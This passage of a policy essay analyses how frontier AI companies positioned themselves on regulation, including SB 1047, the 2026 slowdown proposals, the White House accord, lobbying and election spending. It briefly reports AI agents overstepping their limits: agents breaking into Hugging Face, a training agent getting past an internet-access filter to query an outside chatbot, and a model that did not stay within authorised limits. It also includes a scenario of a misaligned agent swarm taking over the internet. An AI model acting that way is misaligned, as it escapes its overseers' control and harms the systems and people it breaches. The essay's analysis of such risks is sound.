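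It proposed deterrence instead. Each developer would decide what went into its safety plan and publish it, and the state could punish developers that lied about their plans. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if a criminal had carried out the attack. The state could still act in advance against an imminent catastrophic risk.

This objection is partly about safety, because a company that thought AI was harmless would not worry that the rules might fail to prevent a disaster. But deterrence works least well for the largest disasters. A company worth $20 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most 2% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. A lawsuit also cannot bring an escaped model back under control.

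The legislature adopted many but not all of Anthropic's amendments. The table is based on the assessment that Anthropic (2024) sent to Governor Newsom on 21 August.

| What Anthropic requested in July | What the August text contained |
|---|---|
| Much less liability before harm | Substantially narrowed, but the attorney general could still seek court orders in advance |
| No Frontier Model Division | Removed, with some of its powers moved to an existing state agency |
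| A developer's liability to depend partly on the quality of its plan | Included |
| Whistleblower protection limited to false statements and breaches of the plan | Not included |
| 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Not included |
| No duty on cloud providers to identify their customers | Not included |

Critics saw the July letter as an attempt to weaken the bill. The Nation (2024) quoted a researcher at a leading company who described safety colleagues as "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". Wiener welcomed most of the proposals but was reluctant to give up the part of the bill that allowed enforcement before harm occurred, which could have forced a careless developer to improve.

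Anthropic thought that bad rules could discredit regulation in general, and that much of the opposition to the bill came from provisions that did little for safety. By this reasoning, cutting those provisions would make the bill better and easier to pass. Whether people saw the amendments as a loss or a gain depended largely on whether they compared the amended bill with the original or with no law.

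Even after the amendments, the bill's main business opponents, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies, asked Newsom in September to veto it, objecting to "kill switches" and to liability "regardless of culpability". That supports the critics, since the concessions had weakened the bill without ending industry's opposition.

People also disagreed about what Anthropic's August letter meant. Amodei wrote that the benefits of the new text "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain. He listed remaining concerns about audits and court orders and did not ask Newsom to sign. In July, Anthropic had promised support only if the legislature adopted every amendment, so the letter is best read as mild approval rather than an endorsement.

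Amodei agreed with OpenAI that, in theory, the federal government might be best placed to handle national security risks. But he expected serious misuse to become possible in as little as one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. In its letter, OpenAI did not say how long states should wait for Congress.

### Musk and the employees

Musk supported the bill in a post on X on 26 August, calling the decision "a tough call" that would upset some people. He said that for more than 20 years he had advocated regulating AI like any other technology that may endanger the public (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). He raised none of the three kinds of objection.

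The bill would probably have required more new work from xAI than from the other three companies. xAI had just opened its Memphis data centre and had not yet published a safety plan, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had one.

Some of the opponents' own staff found the danger from AI serious enough to contradict their employers in public. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, including easier access to biological weapons. The signatories were a small fraction of these companies' workforces, so the statement does not show what most employees thought.

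SB 1047 would also have protected employees who told the authorities about a model capable of critical harm. Existing law mainly covered those who reported violations of the law. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. He believed the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

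Google declined to comment on the whistleblower provisions, and Anthropic wanted to narrow them because it feared leaks of trade secrets. The narrower version would have protected employees who reported a false or broken safety plan, but not those who reported a dangerous model whose developer had followed its plan. Before a model is released, employees may be the only people who know it is dangerous.

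### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill set strict standards for even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of how people used it, for instance whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

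| | The bill would not reduce the risk | Another government should act | It would cost too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | States lack the expertise on weapons | Main argument | Slower innovation; engineers leave |
| Google | Does not address known risks | None reported | California becomes a bad place to develop AI |
| Anthropic, July | The state may set the wrong standards | Only for military uses and rules that duplicate federal ones | Burdensome rules and an unpredictable agency |
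| Anthropic, August | Audits may miss the main safety issues | True in theory, but Congress is too slow | Probably manageable |
| Musk | None | None | None |
| Newsom | Misses small models and ignores how people use AI | Rejected | May curtail innovation |

Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, but rejected the company's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

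His objection to the size threshold is hard to reconcile with his concern for innovation, because a law that also covered small models would burden many more companies. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. His point about use is sound for a system that screens patients or job applicants, but less relevant to a terrorist using an ordinary chatbot or to a model that escapes before release.

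### What one bill can show about motives

OpenAI and Anthropic are the best pair to compare. Both are based in San Francisco, already had safety plans, and expected to train larger models, and they responded to the same text on the same day. The bill would have burdened them in similar ways, so the cost of compliance alone cannot explain why they disagreed. It also doesn't explain why Musk supported the bill, which would have required the most new work from xAI.

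The companies' different expectations of Congress explain the disagreement better, but those expectations may have reflected their interests. A company that wants no binding rules can say it is waiting for a federal law. OpenAI's letter alone does not show whether it was doing this. Its later conduct is better evidence but is mixed, because OpenAI asked the federal government for a voluntary partnership in 2025 and for mandatory duties in 2026.

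Anthropic's position is harder to interpret because a company that wants amendments has a reason to exaggerate its objections until it gets them. Anthropic became more favourable to the bill after the legislature accepted many of its changes, which is consistent with both sincere and exaggerated objections.

Musk and Anthropic also risked fairly little by supporting the bill. Newsom had warned in May that California might over-regulate AI, so they had reason to doubt that he would sign it. If he had been certain to sign, supporting the bill would have meant accepting its burdens as well as praising its aims.

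## The 2026 calls to slow development and the White House accord

In September 2026 the companies again answered the same question within a few days of each other, when Amodei proposed that the industry slow down and Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta all responded in public. Amodei's proposal was much easier to agree with than SB 1047 because it was an essay rather than a detailed legal text with penalties.

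### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports 1,134 signatures at launch, from staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, according to the blogger Simon Willison. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

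The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI research automated by AI. They did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country can slow down alone. The letter therefore did not commit their employers to anything. Until then, governments had forced the most visible delays of the summer. The US government froze Anthropic's strongest models with an export-control order and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) notes.

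Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, had written in June that such tools would have to let developers verify that rivals had slowed down and that nobody was secretly using the slowdown to get ahead (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

### Amodei's scenario and three steps

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which showed him what a badly aligned swarm of agents would do.

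He worried that if capabilities grow faster than developers' ability to understand and control their models, a later swarm could be just as misaligned but much more capable. Within 6 to 12 months, he feared, such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The timeline is his own estimate, and he gives no calculation for it. In his scenario, the harm would start inside an AI developer, before any public release.

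Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now believed that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
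2. **Coordination among companies in democratic countries.** They agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

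Anthropic committed only to the first step. That step would let outsiders check a later promise to slow development, but it does not slow development itself. The second step resembles OpenAI's 2023 idea of capping yearly growth in capability.

### The replies

Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Three days before the essay, Lehane had already written that if OpenAI could not meet certain safety standards without slowing the growth of capabilities, it should put the standards first.

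Musk posted "Dario is right". Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Musk also repeated his view that AGI is a greater danger to humanity than nuclear weapons. Hassabis agreed that the pace needed to slow, consistent with his own plan for a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown. Only Altman is reported to have matched Anthropic's specific commitment.

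According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company can hold back an unsafe model without anyone else's agreement, but his argument depends on each company continuing to do so while its competitors release theirs.

### Slowing down alone and together

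A simple example with invented figures shows why that assumption is doubtful. Suppose companies A and B share a market worth $100 billion. If they move at the same speed, each gets $50 billion. If only one slows down, it keeps $20 billion and its rival takes $80 billion. Each company's expected loss from a possible catastrophe is $30 billion if both race, $25 billion if one races, and $5 billion if neither does. The table shows what remains for each company, in billions of dollars.

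| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A 45, B 45 | A −5, B 55 |
| **A races** | A 55, B −5 | A 20, B 20 |

Whatever B does, A is better off racing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and end up with 20, although both would have 45 if they slowed down together. If A slowed down alone, it would lose $30 billion in sales and reduce its expected loss from a catastrophe by only $5 billion. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, as does Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A mutual promise would not be enough, because each company could gain $10 billion by breaking it. A fine of more than $10 billion would make the promise worth keeping.

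The result changes if the companies fear a catastrophe more. Suppose each company's expected loss is $40 billion when one races and $45 billion when both do. A company whose rival slows down then gets $45 billion by slowing down too and only $40 billion by racing. Each would prefer to slow down if it could be sure the other would too, so reliable inspection might be enough without a fine. If executives believe their own warnings, they are closer to this second case, and embedded evaluators are more useful than they seem.

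Competition law makes the agreement itself risky, as it does for the companies planning SAFA. A joint promise to delay better models could look like a deal to restrict output even if its purpose were safety, whereas a company that slows down on its own has made no agreement. Amodei therefore wanted an antitrust waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. Both positions are reasonable, since sharing safety methods is much less likely to cause legal trouble than agreeing on a maximum speed.

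An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, sets out four ways to organise a pause after a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance to pause together, hire one auditor whose findings would require them all to pause, or be required to pause by law. The last option avoids most of the antitrust problem because the companies would be following the government's decision rather than each other's.

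### What the White House accord requires

Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* describes the accord of 29 September as a one-page document signed by Trump and six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Musk. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord mentions that its measures could later become law, but it creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

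The companies promised four layers of oversight, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out in most detail:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

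They also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord names no common auditor and no testing method.

Suppose a signatory's newest model has doubled the speed of the company's research and is designing much of the next model. Under the accord, the company should notice this because it monitors capabilities during training. The internal team and the auditor would confirm that the monitoring works, and the board committee would read their reports. The company could still continue at full speed, because the accord sets no limit on how fast a model may improve its successor and gives no one outside the company the power to stop the company.

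The accord better addresses the break-in at Hugging Face. Companies are specifically supposed to ensure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways, and the monitoring covers training, when such accidents can happen. But the accord does not require companies to give the outside auditor an employee's level of access, and that access is what made Amodei's first step useful. Zuckerberg could sign the accord without changing his mind about a slowdown, because its terms do not include one.

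AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favors an enforced rule that would go much further, a legal limit on risk as measured by independent assessors. The limit could be, for example, less than a 1% existential risk per month. Even that is hardly cautious, since a 1% monthly risk adds up to about 11% over a year. The project admits that the system would take time to prepare and would be hard to run well.

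### What the companies did

The table lists the main pauses, delays and arrangements with evaluators. For OpenAI, Meta and xAI, the entries on pauses and delays run only to early October 2026.

| Company | Pauses and delays | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February to June: held back Mythos. August: halted external cyber tests and paused riskier training environments. November: put off training its next model until January 2027 and paused general releases of new frontier models | Agreed in October to assessment by METR |
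| OpenAI | August: two-week pause in part of its training. September: wider pause for its most capable models; shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Promised on 12 September; some access by December |
| Google | September: withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public at first | Promised in the accord |
| Meta | Delayed its Muse model, as Zuckerberg said in September | Promised in the accord |
| xAI | None reported | Promised in the accord |

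OpenAI took the most action in August and September, mainly in response to its own accidents. On 18 August it announced its two-week pause and said that its largest planned training run was on hold. Both decisions came before Amodei's essay, so the essay cannot have prompted them. On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

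Google endorsed a slower pace but kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the slowdown, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November.

In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. On 30 November he announced that the company had also delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident had caused the delay and that the company had used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that it had also moved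 dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving over 100 more, while smaller research projects continued.

METR, one of Anthropic's evaluators, had already found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which supports the first half of Amodei's scenario. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own proposal in June that evaluators should have no financial interest in the company they examine.

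### Fourteen days or ninety

The delay came with a new proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked Congress for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and safety standards that rise with capability. He wanted risk assessments when a company starts to train a frontier model and when it starts to use one internally, and authorities could stop the training or the internal use. This fits the danger of a model escaping during development much better than his company's June framework, which had mostly relied on restrictions after deployment. Federal law would set a minimum, and most stricter state rules would still be allowed.

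Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a model that significantly advances the frontier would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable, and a regulator could extend the wait. Researchers would have that time to study the model. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with exceptions for safety and security research.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14-day wait absurdly short. He imagines six more generations of models before AI reaches a critical level. Anthropic's waits would then add up to 84 days, while the proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days. The law could therefore provide roughly the extra year that Amodei wanted in September, but Anthropic's rule could not. Both totals are upper limits, because developers could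 keep using their older models for research during each wait.

### Share listings, incumbents and China

Some critics regard the calls as marketing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that Anthropic should not set the pace because it was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. Anthropic went public on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's second essay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or could check the new one, and that the company released two models ten days before the listing.

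Anthropic probably did delay training a new model. In its prospectus of 26 October, it told investors that it had put off the training for more than a month and that safety measures could cost it revenue. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, and a warning about lost revenue is unlikely to attract buyers. It is less clear whether six weeks was much of a sacrifice. Amodei called the delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

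Another complaint is that a slowdown protects the companies already in front. The American Conservative predicts a cartel, because new companies would struggle to pay for compliance. This is a serious objection to agreements among the leaders, who could use them to preserve their ranking, but it is weaker against the waiting period, which applies only to models that advance the frontier. Companies catching up would not have to wait, so the rule would slow the leader most.

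The objection about China had the most political weight. Trump responded to the September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins." Amodei estimated that the American lead over Chinese models was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up only a small part of that lead, but waiting periods that slowed American progress by a year could use up all of it. He wanted tighter export controls to prevent this, but a preprint cited by The New Indian Express reaches a different conclusion. In its model of a race between two rivals, the trailing country stops racing when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times as calling the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI.

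Even governments that wanted to limit the pace of AI development would find the limit hard to verify. Amodei's model was SALT, the Cold War agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites could count missile launchers, but a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one running an existing model. The United States and China have so far agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which can warn the other side of an accident but cannot show how fast either country is developing AI.

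## Where commercial interest explains the positions better than the threat model

Critics of the 2026 calls to slow down suspected that the companies were protecting their lead. The same suspicion applies to most of the companies' other proposals. Assessing it requires working out how each kind of rule would affect a large developer's profits.

### How regulation can pay

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it mainly benefits them. One way it can benefit them is by imposing fixed costs. Suppose a yearly safety audit costs $2 million regardless of company size. The table uses invented figures to compare the effect on three developers, first if every company needs an audit and then if companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt.

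| Company | Yearly revenue | Audit as a share of revenue, no exemption | Audit as a share of revenue, with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $10 million | 20% | 0% |
| Growing developer | $600 million | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| Frontier developer | $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without the exemption, the rule would cost the start-up a fifth of its revenue and barely affect the frontier developer. A large company that wanted fewer competitors would therefore support the rule without the exemption. The exemption removes that advantage, and even a company just above the threshold pays only a third of one per cent of its revenue. The state frontier laws use the same threshold for most of their duties, so they are a much smaller barrier to newcomers than the cost of training a frontier model.

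Delays and lawsuits can cost a large company far more than an audit. If a regulator holds back a new model and this costs the frontier developer 1% of its yearly revenue, it loses $200 million, a hundred times the price of the audit. A 1% chance each year of paying $10 billion in damages has an expected cost of $100 million a year. The company would gain a great deal by accepting the audit in exchange for protection from such lawsuits.

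A large developer acting only on commercial interest would accept audits and published plans, oppose any power to block its models, and seek protection from liability. OpenAI's positions since 2025 closely match this pattern, except that it gave up most of its request for liability protection in 2026. Anthropic's June 2026 framework does not match it, because Anthropic proposed giving the government power to block models and did not ask for protection from state lawsuits.

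A single national rule costs a company less to follow than several state laws, especially if it is weaker than they are. Having no rule at all can be most profitable for a company that wants to release models sooner than its more careful rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that large technology firms have often used existing rules to their advantage rather than seeking new barriers. For example, developers invoke the fair use doctrine against copyright lawsuits.

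### Research on corporate influence

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, explains why AI is especially prone to regulatory capture. The technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than the companies do. Officials who recognise this gap ask for expert advice, and the dominant companies that supply it have an interest in the result.

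Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested one version of this theory, information capture, in which companies gain control over a decision through the volume and complexity of the technical material they submit. They collected 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI from ten US agencies. They removed very short submissions and mass mailings from the responses, which left 2,664 comments, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

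Comments from businesses contained less evidence than other comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Commenters of every type cited their own work, though a few organisations accounted for more than half of self-citations. Tran and colleagues found little evidence that public comments alone lead to information capture.

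That is useful evidence against one channel of influence, but the study measures what commenters supplied, not what officials believed. An official might give one comment from Google more weight than ten from universities, and counting comments misses private meetings.

Research on other industries gives mixed results. According to the review by Tran and colleagues, early studies found little sign that business had too much influence over agency rules, but later ones found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had too much. A study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a rule can match a group's wishes without the group having captured the regulator.

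*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as presenting AI development as a race against hostile states, and says this framing encourages acceleration rather than regulation. The description is fair to OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House but fits Anthropic less well, because Anthropic cited the same race in arguing for export controls while also supporting state safety laws.

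Few records let anyone compare a company's public statements with its private lobbying. The clearest example is still OpenAI's 2022 white paper on the EU AI Act, which became public only because TIME requested it from the European Commission. American law requires companies to name the bills they lobbied on and the institutions they contacted, but not to say what they asked for.

### Federal lobbying

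The latest federal lobbying disclosures cover July to September 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more on lobbying that quarter than in any before. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* gives only Google's usual level of spending, but Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) gives an exact figure for Google from a year earlier. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) provides the figures for the first half of 2026.

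| Company | July to September 2026 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | $3.53 million in the first half of 2026 |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | $2.22 million in the first half of 2026 |
| Google | Regularly more than $3 million a quarter | $3.6 million in July to September 2025 |
| xAI | No figure in these reports | None |

Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Its spending is now about forty times that minimum. Google's lobbying operation is still much larger. Fortune (2026) reported that its parent company, Alphabet, employed 88 federal lobbyists in early 2026, though many work on subjects such as privacy and trade.

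The lobbying topics are more informative than the totals. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cybersecurity evaluations, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Anthropic lobbied on topics including export controls, child safety and a bill to make data centre developers pay electricity costs that now fall on households. The bill could raise Anthropic's costs, but its filing does not show whether the company supported or opposed it.

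Anthropic spent more than OpenAI while asking Congress for stricter rules, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, exaggerated when he told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted by PYMNTS, made the better-supported point that the companies were lobbying as much for government support of their industry as against regulation.

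### Leading the Future and Public First

Companies and their executives spent far more on the 2026 elections than on lobbying. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, a super PAC started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) notes that OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly helped conceive the group, while the company emphasises that the group is independent. The Brockmans gave another $25 million to Trump's super PAC, according to The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super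 PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives*.

The group copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a large fund, using it to punish opponents, and rewarding friendly candidates in both parties. The threat can influence legislators even if the group never spends money against them. But Transformer's *A deal not worth making* says there is only weak evidence that Fairshake swung elections.

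Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, launched a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the network's non-profit. The non-profit later reported raising $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. At its latest quarterly rate, Anthropic would need almost five years to spend that much on federal lobbying.

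Sledge reports that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending the company's donation on elections. The condition limits what Anthropic paid for directly, but the donation may have freed other donors' money for campaigns. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million personally.

The gift was meant to advance transparency rules, a strong federal framework, chip export controls, and targeted regulation of AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. In the same announcement, Anthropic warned that AI systems could act outside their users' control. Transparency rules would do a little to address that danger, but the targeted regulation covered only misuse.

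### The contests and the results

Leading the Future began with primaries, spending more than $1 million to help the Democrat Melissa Bean in Illinois and $1.4 million on four Republicans in Texas, all of whom won or reached a runoff, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had defeated Bores, but the winner was not an opponent of AI safety laws. The side that spent more lost, so the result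 is poor evidence that money decided the race.

Both networks largely withdrew from close races after that. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge. The main exception was South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Leading the Future also supported Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost in November.

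| Group | Money | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Spent at least $54 million | 41 of 48 elected, with two races not yet called |
| Public First | Spent more than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 elected |
| Meta's committees | Received $65 million from Meta and refunded $25 million | State candidates in both parties; no comparable tally |

The first two rows come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. An independent tracker that Stan cites counts only $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, so the networks' totals may include other kinds of spending.

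Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates who were going to win anyway. It also could not count on their support. It spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the new Republican governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

Public First's losing candidates included several Republicans, whose party did badly nationwide. But it helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law. These two may matter more than two seats usually would, because they know how to write AI laws.

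Meta opposed a patchwork of state AI laws and concentrated on state elections. It gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to a committee for California (Freeman, 2026, *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates*). Two more committees, one for each party, started in Texas and Illinois (The Decoder, *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*).

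Meta then took back $25 million in July and August. A company spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them (Anastasakos, 2026, *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*). In California, the Meta committee had spent about $1.2 million to support Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor.

Google was less visible but also took part. CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) calculates that Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of the money given to outside groups in California's legislative races. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, several times the combined spending of the two AI networks. His businesses and political aims extend far beyond AI, so his spending is weak evidence of xAI's policy.

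The Nation found that the ads usually avoided the subject of AI. Democratic voters heard that a candidate would stand up to Trump, and Republican voters heard that Trump had endorsed one. The campaigns therefore did little to persuade the public of either side's account of the dangers.

Some donors had doubts before the election. Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after heavy criticism from the company's employees over the Bores race, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The employees may have done more to restrain Brockman than any rival's spending did.

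### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. He was reacting to an essay in which Anthropic's Jack Clark described his fear of increasingly capable AI systems.

The accusation is that Anthropic exaggerates the danger and would profit from the resulting rules. Amodei answered the claim about profit within days, pointing out that SB 53 exempts smaller companies and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic added that good regulation means more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

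On SB 53, Anthropic has the better argument, because the audit example shows how little a law with such an exemption burdens start-ups.

The charge of commercial interest is stronger in other cases. Anthropic's proposals would often require more change from its rivals than from itself, and SAFA, the standards body it is planning with OpenAI and Google, could favour its founders. Anthropic also markets itself as the careful developer, which gives customers who worry about AI a reason to prefer it. A warning that a model is dangerous also works as advertising, because it suggests that the model is powerful.

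None of this shows that the warnings are false. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, before they had a product to protect, and Hugging Face has since given the public a real example of agents escaping control. Sacks also weakened the accusation in July 2026 by praising Hassabis's industry-funded standards body, which carries a greater risk of regulatory capture than a law requiring published safety plans.

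### The dispute with the Defense Department

In early 2026 Anthropic made an enemy of the government, which a company trying to capture it would avoid. Anthropic had held a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. The department demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

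At the end of February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the department. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

Losing the contract cost Anthropic at most 3% of the $7 billion a year it was earning by October 2025. The label was more dangerous because it could also drive away military contractors that used Claude. Anthropic could not know how far the government would go.

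The refusal fits Amodei's fear that governments will use AI to seize power, since mass surveillance could help them do it. Refusing probably also won Anthropic some goodwill among engineers and customers who dislike military AI, but a company trying to raise profits could not sensibly have relied on that. The dispute is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will accept commercial losses for some of its convictions. It is weaker evidence about the rest of its policy, because a company can refuse to support mass surveillance and still favour safety rules that suit its business.

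Other companies have accepted costs too, mostly by delaying their own products. Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and both lost sales as a result. But these decisions also protected the companies from the blame and lawsuits that a disaster would bring, so they are weaker evidence of motive than a fight with a major customer.

### What a share listing changes

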